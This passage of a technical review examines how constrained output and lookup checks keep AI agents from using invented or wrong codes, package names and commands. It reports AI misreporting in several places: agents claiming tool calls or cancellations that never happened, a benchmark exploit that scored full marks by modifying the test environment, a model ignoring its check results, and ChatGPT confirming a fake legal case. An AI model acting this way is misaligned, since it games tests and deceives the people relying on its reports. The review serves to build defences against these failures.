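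The researchers tested five models from 2023 and 2024, each with about 7 or 8 billion parameters. They compared PackMonitor with retrieval and with a self-check, in which the model reviews its own answer. The table gives the share of package names that did not exist.

| Model | No help | Retrieval | Self-check | PackMonitor | Extra time with PackMonitor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Coder | 8.39% | 5.77% | 7.55% | 0% | 13% |
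| CodeLlama | 6.27% | 5.94% | 3.98% | 0% | 24% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder | 3.25% | 3.33% | 1.95% | 0% | 7% |
| Llama 3 | 4.93% | 4.79% | 3.93% | 0% | 28% |
| Llama 3.1 | 5.71% | 5.15% | 4.22% | 0% | 8% |

Liu and colleagues put the extra time at no more than 0.3 seconds per answer, though their measurements show almost 0.6 seconds for CodeLlama. The program first has to convert the list into a form it can search one character at a time, which takes 4.4 seconds for 700,000 names. Loading a saved copy takes less than a tenth of a second. Without the saved copy, answers took about three to six times as long as they did without the program.

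Retraining is a more damaging alternative. Spracklen and colleagues trained DeepSeek-Coder and CodeLlama on examples without invented names, which cut the models' rates of inventing names to 2.66% and 10.27% on a different set of prompts. But DeepSeek-Coder's score on HumanEval, a programming test, fell from 72.6% to 45.7%, and CodeLlama's fell from 18.3% to 4.3%. PackMonitor left every model's score unchanged, which is unsurprising because HumanEval tasks are short functions that give a model little reason to install anything.

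Without PackMonitor, DeepSeek-Coder gave 1,847 package names, 155 of them invented. With PackMonitor, it gave 1,648, all of them real. Whether the real packages suited the tasks matters more, but Liu and colleagues did not check this.

An example in the PackMonitor paper suggests that limiting a model to listed package names can still lead it to the wrong package. A model asked to install Protocol Buffers, a Google data format, may write `google-protobuf`, which is not on the list, instead of the correct name, `protobuf`. Once the model has written "google", PackMonitor can lead it only to a listed name that begins with "google", so the model would install a real but probably useless package.

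PackMonitor also covers only the `pip install` commands in a chat. Agents often write package names into separate requirements files, which the researchers leave to later work.

### What a guarantee can cover

Yu (2025), in *Hybrid-Code v2*, gives a short proof that a system for ICD-10 coding cannot assign a nonexistent code. A small medical model, BioMistral-7B, and a stored set of rules suggest codes, which then go through five checks. The proof needs only the first of these, which looks up the code in the official codebook:

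1. Let C be the set of all codes in the codebook.
2. The first check rejects any code that is not in C.
3. The system assigns a code only if it passes every check.
4. Every assigned code is therefore in C.

The argument doesn't depend on how the model works, so it holds even for a very bad model. It requires that every code goes through the check and that the stored codebook matches the official edition.

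The guarantee holds whether or not a code matches the patient's condition. A program that assigned J18.9 (pneumonia) to everyone would meet it, as would a hospital that swapped two patients' codes. Yu acknowledges this and distinguishes a code that does not exist from a valid code for a condition the patient does not have.

The other four checks are meant to catch the second kind of error. They look for supporting text, phrases such as "no evidence of", past conditions, and pairs of codes that ICD rules forbid. Three of them depend on similarity scores or word patterns, which can fail. Yu reports that 12% of the codes assigned across 5,000 hospital records were still wrong.

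The measurements are much less reliable than the proof. The share of correct codes is 92% in the abstract but 88% in the results. In one setting, GPT-4 supposedly got 90% of its codes right while 18% did not exist, which adds up to more than 100%. Yu also reports that 8% of codes did not exist after he removed only the check for negated conditions. That contradicts the proof, because the codebook check was still in place.

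Cheng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond ICD Codes*, provide better evidence on codes that are valid but wrong. They trained four small models on hospital records and restricted the output to valid codes. Only 55% to 61% of the codes their system assigned matched the hospital's. The hospital's codes also contain mistakes, but hardly enough to explain the gap.

The results were far worse for rare codes. In a test of the smallest model, codes that appeared more than 500 times in training had an F1 of 63%, while the roughly 70% of codes that appeared ten times or fewer had an F1 of 4%. Restricting the output keeps a model from inventing a rare code but doesn't help it learn when to use one.

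Cheng and colleagues also replaced the ICD codes with new identifiers that start the same way for conditions with similar meanings. This raised F1 by 1.3 to 8 points compared with having the model write ICD codes directly. But the model still writes from left to right, and they warn that an early mistake can confine it to the wrong branch.

### Errors that become harder to see

The main objection to constrained output is that it can hide errors. A nonexistent code can fail a lookup and alert somebody, but a valid code for the wrong condition passes it. In the SNOMED CT study, constrained output would have turned all of Opus's nonexistent codes into real ones. Some might have been right, but the rest would have added to the much larger number of real but wrong codes.

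*The Constraint Tax* (Ray, 2026) measured a similar effect in three small models with up to 1.7 billion parameters. The models solved simple problems and gave their answers in a fixed format with named fields. In one condition the format was only an instruction in the prompt, and in the other the software enforced it.

| Result | Format requested | Format enforced |
|---|---|---|
| Valid format, right answer | 12.0% | 11.0% |
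| Valid format, wrong answer | 49.5% | 88.9% |
| Invalid format | 38.5% | Almost none |

The models gave about as many usable right answers whether or not the software enforced the format. But enforcement cut the share of answers that a program could have caught as invalid from more than a third to almost none, and nearly nine in ten answers given under enforcement were wrong.

In a separate test, a model with 1.5 billion parameters created 200 calendar entries. All of them were valid in both conditions, but enforcement cut the share of correct entries from 91.5% to 48.0%. In one case the user asked for a 30-minute meeting and the model booked 180 minutes, which a calendar would accept. All 104 entries that were wrong with enforcement had the wrong duration, so the problem may be limited to that field.

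These formats fixed the structure of the answer but did not restrict it to a list of codes. Larger models may also be less affected, although a model with 3 billion parameters still lost 15 points in Ray's main test. *Constrained Decoding Eliminates Structural Failures in Small LLMs (2026)* likewise reports that enforcing the format made every answer valid but did not fix errors of meaning, such as leaving out a required action.

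*Constrained Decoding (2026)* argues the opposite. If the model's reasoning stays the same, restricting the final answer generally improves it, because probability moves from invalid answers to valid ones. This must be broadly right for identifiers, since a nonexistent code is always wrong and replacing it with a real one cannot lower the number of right answers. But it can make wrong answers more harmful, as when an agent installs the wrong package instead of getting an error.

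The objection also holds only if an invented identifier causes a visible error. In Chethan's factories, it often produced an empty result, which the model misread. Whether constrained output hides errors therefore depends on how the software would have handled an invented identifier.

Developers can avoid part of the problem by rejecting an invalid value instead of steering the model to a valid one. Yu's system drops any code that is not in the codebook. This may leave the record without a code, but it does not replace the invalid code with a false one.

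### Adding "none of these"

One remedy is to add "none of these" to the list. Lee (2026), in *Repair, Not Improvement*, tested this on three Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters. Each request came with ten tools. One of the tools was suitable in 200 requests, and none was in another 200, where the right answer was "None". Lee ran every request in English and Korean.

Restricting the models to the ten names and "None" helped them pick the right tool when there was one. But in four of the six combinations of model and language, it made them worse at declining than when they wrote freely, by up to 29.5 points. The other two combinations showed no clear change. The largest model correctly declined 57% of the English requests when it wrote freely and 48% when it had to choose from the list.

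One possible reason is that a model can decline in many ways when it writes freely, but only with one exact word when it must choose from the list. If the model was about to begin a sentence explaining that no tool fits, the program rules that sentence out and rescales the probabilities of the remaining options. A "none of these" entry is still necessary, because the model cannot decline without it, but developers should test how often the model uses it.

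Letting the model reason before it chooses a value may help. Ray recommends letting it work out the answer freely and applying the format afterwards. His calendar test of this method kept the full 91.5%, but only because a program copied the answers the model had already given. A model that fills in the final field itself can still make mistakes. *Thinking Before Constraining (2026)* found that this approach usually helped but sometimes recorded the wrong value from a worked solution.

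### Confidence thresholds and human review

A program can also measure how much probability it removed. In the heart-failure example, it removed 90% at the last digit, which is a strong sign that the right code is missing from the list. The program could then stop and ask a person.

Lee found some support for this idea. He measured the probability that the models gave to forbidden words at the start of their answers. This probability strongly predicted how much the restriction hurt when it was above about 48%, but not when it was lower. Lee did not test a rule that stops the model at some threshold, and the 48% figure comes from three small models. His measurement would also miss the heart-failure case, where the model favors words outside the list only at the end, so a program should check every step.

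The figure can be high even when the list contains the right entry, for example because the model would otherwise have begun its answer with "The code is". Developers who use a commercial model over the internet may not be able to see these probabilities.

The evidence for human review is weaker. Yu suggests that his system could fill in codes for professional coders to review, but he did not test this or compare its codes with theirs. Constrained output may make the reviewers' job harder, since all the codes they see are valid and none stands out. It would help to show them the code the model would have written without the list. They would also need more time than the VA's staff had with their contracts.

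### When a list will not work

Constrained output is unsuitable when nobody has a complete list. A company may use private packages that are not on PyPI, and a newly described disease may not have a code yet. If the right value is missing, even a perfect model must choose a wrong one or decline. In Chethan's system, software rejected three valid fault codes because it was still using the list for an aerospace factory after he had switched to a pharmaceutical one.

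To remedy this, Chethan had the simulator and the tools read the same file, so that the two could not diverge. He also made the software reload the list after each switch. Real organisations often get their lists from someone else and have to keep fetching new copies, which exposes them to the same risks as the outdated package lists in Churilov's study.

Even a long list can be practical to enforce. PackMonitor handled 700,000 names, far more than the roughly 78,000 codes in ICD-10-CM, and could rebuild its list within seconds after a daily update. Other software can take longer to prepare, up to 19.5 seconds for one complex format in *Constrained Decoding Eliminates Structural Failures in Small LLMs*. That delay is tolerable once a day, but not if every request needs a different list.

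A more serious difficulty is that a prompt can hold six station codes but not 700,000 package names. The program can still block invented names, but the model has to choose the right real name without seeing the full list. Retrieval can shorten the list enough to fit, but it may leave out the right entry, as probably happened with SNOMED CT.

A list also cannot settle a dispute about the category itself, such as which of the veterans' contracts were "munchable".

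## Checking a classification before the agent acts

A label from a permitted list can still be wrong for the case, so it has to be checked before the agent acts. The easiest check is to ask the model whether its answer is right, but this is unreliable.

### Asking the model whether its answer is real

In *Mata v. Avianca*, the lawyer Steven Schwartz asked ChatGPT whether one of the decisions it had invented, *Varghese v. China Southern Airlines*, was real. ChatGPT answered that the case "does indeed exist" and that he could find it on the legal databases Westlaw and LexisNexis.

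ChatGPT told Schwartz that a nonexistent case was real, but it is unclear when he asked. According to *Opinion and Order on Sanctions* (Castel, 2023), his first affidavit suggested that the answer had misled him before the decisions went to the court. Twelve days later, he declared that he had asked only after Judge Castel raised the possibility of sanctions, when he already suspected the case was fake. Castel counted the change of story as evidence of bad faith.

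Schwartz also tried a better check, which was to search for the full *Varghese* decision. He could not find it but cited it anyway, because he assumed ChatGPT could not make up a case. He told the court he had thought a missing case might be unpublished or hard to get. An agent can fail the same way if nobody has specified what it must do after an unsuccessful lookup.

A careless lookup might have seemed to confirm the invented decision, because its docket number and its citation in the Federal Reporter, a series of published judgments, each belong to a real case with a different name. Only comparing the names would have exposed the mismatch.

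### How well newer models spot false references

In *HALLMARK*, Kim, Brendel and Reizinger (2026) gave 12 models references to research papers and asked whether each was genuine, without letting them look anything up. The false references included invented papers and real papers with wrong details, such as the wrong conference. This tests the same ability as self-checking, although the models had not written the references themselves.

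| Model | False references flagged | Genuine references flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 91.6% | 16.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 90.6% | 15.4% |
| GPT-5.4 | 76.7% | 22.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 47.6% | 5.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 91.1% | 70.2% |

The two Claude models did far better than the older models that Lee and Lindsey asked to pick out fake diagnosis codes. But the genuine references came mostly from well-known machine-learning conferences, so the result may not apply to codes. DeepSeek's high score in the first column means little, because it also rejected most of the genuine references.

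Most of the models also flagged too many papers published after their training data ended. A model that checks codes from memory would probably have the same trouble with recently added codes.

With database lookups, GPT-5.1 caught 96.7% of the false references, up from 83.7%, but its false alarms rose from 41.1% to 47.8%. It tended to flag a reference as soon as one search found nothing. The best results came from running a fixed program first and passing only the uncertain references to a model. With Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the second stage, this caught 99.0% and wrongly flagged 3.7%. Kim and colleagues developed the program alongside the test, so they treat these figures as an upper bound. *CiteAudit* (2026) likewise found that existing tools often struggle to catch false references without rejecting genuine ones.

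The evidence on models that revise their own answers is mixed. *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?* (2026) found that revision improved results, most consistently on tasks whose answers are easy to verify. In *Structure Enables Effective Self-Localization of Errors in LLMs* (2026), models that repeatedly checked their own answers rejected more and more of the correct ones, and self-correction "breaks more than it fixes".

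The two findings are compatible because only some answers contain everything needed to check them. A model can check the word count of a sentence it has written by recounting, but a disease's code is assigned by an issuing body, so the model can't work it out by reasoning further.

Invented codes are usually plausible, and plausible errors are also harder to catch. In *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors* (2026), researchers showed a model wrong answers that it had not produced. The model changed the answer in 99% of trials when the wrong answer was unrelated to the question, but in only 75% when it was hard to tell from the correct one.

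### A battery shipment, step by step

In this hypothetical example, an agent books transport for a company that sells cordless drills. A customer orders 40 drills with a spare battery for each, and the booking form requires a UN number, the four-digit identifier for a type of dangerous goods. A United Nations committee of experts maintains these numbers in its Model Regulations, which it revises every two years. Four entries are relevant to this order.

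| UN number | What the entry covers |
|---|---|
| 3480 | Lithium-ion batteries |
| 3481 | Lithium-ion batteries contained in equipment or packed with equipment |
| 3551 | Sodium-ion batteries with organic electrolyte |
| 3552 | Sodium-ion batteries contained in equipment or packed with equipment, with organic electrolyte |

The committee added the two sodium-ion entries in the 23rd revised edition, published in 2023. (The electrolyte is the material in a battery that carries charge between its two ends.)

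The order record reads "40 lithium-ion battery packs, 18 V", so the agent proposes 3480 as the label. It should write down the entry's name and number, and the facts it relied on.

A program searches for 3480 in the edition that applies to the shipment and checks that the name listed there matches the agent's. The program has to use the issuing body's list, because a web search can return a fabricated disease and anyone can register a package name. If the number is missing or is listed under a different name, the agent must not continue. In this example, the number and the name both match.

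The agent should also compare the entry with the goods. The packing list shows that each spare battery travels in the same box as a drill, so the batteries are "packed with equipment" and the right UN number is 3481. The difference matters because air freight rules bar lithium-ion batteries shipped alone from passenger aircraft. Neither the existence check nor someone reading only the order record could have caught this error.

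If the supplier has switched to sodium-ion batteries and nobody has updated the order record, the agent would still propose a lithium-ion number, and that number would pass the lookup. The agent would find the change in the manufacturer's data sheet and would then have to consider 3552. That entry requires an organic electrolyte, so it excludes sodium-ion batteries with a water-based one. If the data sheet does not name the electrolyte, the agent cannot finish the comparison.

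The agent records the entry's number, edition and wording, along with the documents it compared. Somebody can then repeat the check, and the company can find the affected shipments if a later edition changes the entry.

The agent can book the transport if documents support every condition in the entry. If one fact is missing and somebody can supply it, the agent should ask for it. "Is the electrolyte organic?" is easier to answer properly than "Do you approve UN 3552?" If the documents contradict each other, or no entry fits, the agent should stop and pass the case to a person who can inspect the goods.

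### Checking commands before they run

Althoubi (2026), in *Look Before You Leap*, tested the lookup step on shell commands, the typed instructions that agents give to a computer. He collected 1,986 valid commands from a public reference that people maintain and altered them to make 7,944 invalid ones, divided equally among four kinds of error: a nonexistent program, broken syntax, an unsupported long option, and an unsupported short option. The full set covers 482 programs.

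One software tool inspects each command before it runs. It first has the shell parse the command, then looks for the named program on the computer, and then compares the command's options with those in the program's help text. It caught 95.8% of the invalid commands and wrongly flagged 10.0% of the valid ones.

All of the false alarms came from the check on options. The software had missed some real options in the help texts, so its list was incomplete, like the old package lists that made real packages look invented. The checks on syntax and program names raised no false alarms, but they caught only half of the invalid commands.

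Four in five test commands were invalid, so 97.5% of the alarms were justified. A working agent presumably makes far fewer mistakes. If we assume that 5% of its commands are invalid, then 10,000 commands would include 500 invalid and 9,500 valid ones. The software would catch 479 of the invalid commands (95.8%) and wrongly flag 950 of the valid ones (10.0%), so only about one alarm in three would be justified.

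The next table applies the same calculation to the other versions that Althoubi tested.

| Checks used | Invalid commands caught, of 500 | False alarms | Alarms that are justified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Syntax, program name and all options | 479 | 950 | 34% |
| The same, without judging ambiguous options | 479 | 665 | 42% |
| Syntax, program name and long options only | 368 | 219 | 63% |
| Syntax and program name only | 250 | 0 | 100% |

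Ignoring ambiguous options improved the results in the second row, but in real use it might lower the number of invalid commands caught. It could not do so in this test because none of the invalid commands contained an ambiguous option. The other rows also depend on the equal mix of errors, which may not resemble the mistakes that models make.

The false alarms matter even more if agents make fewer mistakes than this. At an error rate of 1%, only about one alarm in eleven from the full version would be justified. Althoubi tried just 42 commands written by a Claude model, and all were valid, so the true rate is unknown.

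He suggests blocking a command when an exact check fails and only warning the agent when an option looks suspicious. The battery agent could use the same approach. The program can block a UN number that is missing from a complete list, because that number is certainly wrong, but it should only question a description that doesn't seem to match the goods.

In a second experiment, Althoubi tested 640 edits to program files. When an edit identified its target by line number and the file had shifted by one line, the software changed the wrong lines in 99.1% of cases and reported no error. Edits that quoted the text to be replaced, and required an exact match, either changed the right text or failed visibly. This is a good reason to make an agent write the name of an entry beside its number. A wrong number can point to another real entry without anyone noticing, but a program can detect the error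 if the name doesn't match the number.

### Which rules a program can check

Automating the comparison step first requires deciding which conditions a program can test and which need judgment. *Not Self-Decidable* (Rhodes, 2026) gives the example of a firm that must disclose material conflicts of interest within three business days. A program can count the days, but deciding whether a conflict is "material" takes judgment.

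In one study, four models (two of Anthropic's Claude models, GPT-4o and Llama 3.1) sorted rules by whether a program could check them. The models agreed almost perfectly on clear cases but not on legal text. Of 231 conditions taken from the EU's AI Act and American financial guidance, GPT-4o classified 41 as checkable and Llama 3.1 classified 145.

The models made a more dangerous error on 73 conditions from the rules of a working credit agent. All four tended to classify conditions that needed judgment as checkable. GPT-4o did so for 71% of those conditions, and Claude Opus, which had the lowest rate, for 29%. A condition misclassified this way gets an automatic pass or fail, and no person considers it.

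These percentages are very uncertain because only 24 of the 73 conditions needed judgment. The 95% interval runs from roughly 51% to 85% for GPT-4o and from about 15% to 49% for Opus. Twenty of the 24 were mixed cases that Rhodes counted as judgment. If those count as checkable instead, only four judgment conditions remain, though GPT-4o still made the most errors on those four and Opus the fewest. All the conditions come from one agent, and Rhodes works for a company in this field. A newer reasoning model that he added later misclassified 92% of the judgment conditions in the credit agent's rules, worse than the original four models, so the problem may not be confined to old models.

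Using several models helped only when their errors differed. On the legal text, 97% of the conditions that all four models called checkable were checkable, according to labels that came mostly from a model. On the credit agent's rules, the models shared the same mistake, so the figure fell to 83%, compared with 67% for the whole set.

Rhodes also tried using a model as a judge. He had software write a check for each condition and kept those whose results agreed with the judge's. Checks that agreed more with the judge in the trial cases also agreed more later, but higher agreement did not make it more likely that a program could settle the condition. If the judge has the same blind spot as the other models, a check with that blind spot will pass.

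One of the credit agent's rules forbids it to set the field `customer_consent_logged` to "true" without the customer's explicit consent. An automated check of that field would only confirm what the agent itself had entered. Rhodes therefore accepts a check only if it reads records that the agent cannot change. In the battery example, the warehouse's packing record is much better evidence than a "packed with equipment" field that the agent filled in.

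This stricter method accepted 20 of the 73 conditions, three of them wrongly. Requiring all four models to agree accepted 41, seven of them wrongly. The improvement in accuracy, from 83% to 85%, is too small to mean much with so few conditions.

Rhodes argues that regulators write too many rules for people to sort them all in advance. That is a fair objection for an agent that must follow all of financial law. But for a single scheme with a limited number of relevant entries, such as the one for batteries, specialists could sort the entries once and review their work with each new edition.

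### Whether the agent really looked

An agent can claim to have checked UN 3481 in the current edition without opening that edition. *Tool Receipts, Not Zero-Knowledge Proofs* (Basu, 2026) proposes a way to test such claims. The model does not control the software that runs the agent's tools. For every call, this software creates a receipt with the tool's name, the time, and a digital fingerprint of the request and of the result. It signs the receipt with a secret key that the model never receives, so the model cannot forge one.

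When the agent reports a result, it must name the receipt that supports it. A second program then looks for the receipt and compares the claim with the stored facts. For example, if the agent says a search found no entry, the receipt must show an empty result.

Basu tested the method on 1,800 artificial scenarios, 1,200 of which contained an error that he had inserted.

| Inserted error | Caught |
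|---|---|
| A tool call that never happened | 94.2% |
| "Nothing found" when the tool had found something | 91.3% |
| A wrong fact from a real result | 89.1% |
| A wrong count from a real result | 87.6% |
| A conclusion presented as a direct result | 82.3% |
| A source the agent never fetched | 78.4% |

The method wrongly flagged 4% of the clean scenarios and added less than 15 milliseconds to a response. It missed 5.8% of the invented tool calls, which is hard to explain because a missing receipt should be detectable every time. Unfetched sources were the hardest to catch, partly because the software has to visit web pages that may block it or change. Agents may also make subtler errors than the ones Basu inserted.

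A receipt proves that a lookup took place and what it returned. If the agent consulted an outdated list, the receipt will be valid but the label may be wrong. A receipt also cannot show that the agent understood the entry. In the battery example, the receipt for 3480 would be valid even though the classification was wrong.

The outcome of an action needs checking, as the lookup does. *Veritas* (Zhang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) presents a system that writes programs to judge whether an agent has completed a task. When the agent's messages conflict with the database, the system relies on the database, because an agent can write that it has cancelled a booking without cancelling it. The paper also describes an exploit that got full marks on three well-known tests for agents without solving any task. The tests ran in an environment that the agent could modify.

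When the model-written checking programs in this study were wrong, they mostly rejected correct work. That is safer than approving bad work, but it adds to the false alarms that somebody has to clear.

### When a lookup settles nothing

Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*, gave models a tool that tests whether a web link works. If the page is missing, the tool searches the Wayback Machine, an archive of old web pages, to find out whether it ever existed. This distinguishes dead links from invented ones. An agent can similarly check older editions of a register to distinguish withdrawn codes from those that never existed.

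With the tool, the share of failed links fell from 16.0% to 0.6% for GPT-5.1, from 6.1% to 0.1% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and from 4.9% to 0.8% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. The paper also reports that 1.8% of GPT-5.1's final links were still invented, which is inconsistent with 0.6%, so the exact figure is doubtful, though the improvement is large either way.

A smaller model, GPT-5-nano, called the tool but often ignored the results. It kept proposing links that the tool had already flagged, in one case for 14 rounds, and 7.5% of its final links did not work. Schwartz did much the same with *Varghese*. The software around the agent should enforce the result of a check, because the model may not act on it.

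The tool could not check 10% to 20% of the links, mostly because websites blocked it or demanded payment. When Rao and colleagues opened 600 of these in a real browser, 89% worked or were merely blocked. A program that treated "could not check" as "does not exist" would have rejected many good links.

Even a completed search can miss a real entry. In *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters* (2026), researchers used a model to search the web for 75 references that their software had classified as invented. The model judged eight to be real, though it could have been wrong about some of them.

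Two good sources can also disagree. The UN's Model Regulations are recommendations, and the rules for air, sea, road and rail adopt them on different timetables. For a while after 2023, the UN text had entries for sodium-ion batteries that might not yet have been in the rules for a particular route. An agent that always preferred the newest text could then have used a UN number that the carrier's system rejected. The company should decide beforehand which text governs each route and date. If the agent finds a conflict that this decision doesn't cover, it should show both texts to a person instead of choosing between them.

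### How strict the check should be

Automatic checks are fast. Althoubi's software took about 2.6 milliseconds for a typical command, plus up to a few seconds the first time it read each program's help text. In Basu's system, revisiting cited web pages took 200 to 500 milliseconds. A model acting as a judge usually takes several seconds, and a person may take hours to answer a question that arrives at night.

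The larger cost is the time people spend on false alarms. Stopping at an alarm is worthwhile if

share of alarms justified × harm prevented > share of alarms false × cost of a false stop.

If one alarm in three is justified, stopping is worthwhile only when the harm prevented by a justified stop is more than twice the harm caused by a false one. If one in eleven is justified, it has to be more than ten times as great. A clerk can check a packing list in a few minutes, while a wrongly declared battery could contribute to a fire on an aircraft, so the battery agent should stop even if most of its alarms are false. The same rule would make little sense for an agent that sorts holiday photographs, because its mistakes do little harm.

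This calculation assumes that the person who reviews the alarm will get it right. In *Mata*, a second lawyer, Peter LoDuca, signed the brief written by Schwartz, his colleague of more than twenty years. LoDuca said that he was "basically looking for a flow" and for large grammatical errors, and he read none of the cited decisions. When Judge Castel demanded copies of the decisions, LoDuca looked over and signed a sworn statement that Schwartz had prepared, and Castel found no evidence that LoDuca had asked any questions.

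Reviewers are obviously tempted to approve classifications out of habit, though one case cannot show how often they do. They come to trust an agent that has been right for months as they would an old colleague, and a reviewer who has dismissed twenty false alarms in a row will probably spend less time on the next one. A company could measure this by occasionally inserting a wrong label and counting how often reviewers catch it. It can also help reviewers by showing the wording of the entry beside the evidence about the goods.

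How strict the check should be depends heavily on whether the company can undo the action. Basu's system lets developers choose whether a discrepancy blocks an agent's response, adds a warning or has no effect. He recommends blocking for an agent that trades on financial markets. The battery agent needs different settings within a single job.

| Action | Can the company undo it? | If the classification is in doubt |
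|---|---|---|
| Draft a price quote | Yes, at almost no cost | Continue, with a warning on the quote |
| Book a collection | Usually, perhaps for a fee | Ask for the missing fact first |
| Hand over the parcel with a signed declaration | No, once the aircraft has left | Stop until a person has resolved the doubt |

An early mistake can remain until the last step if later documents include the number from the quote without the warning. The check before handover should therefore start again from the packing list and the data sheet.
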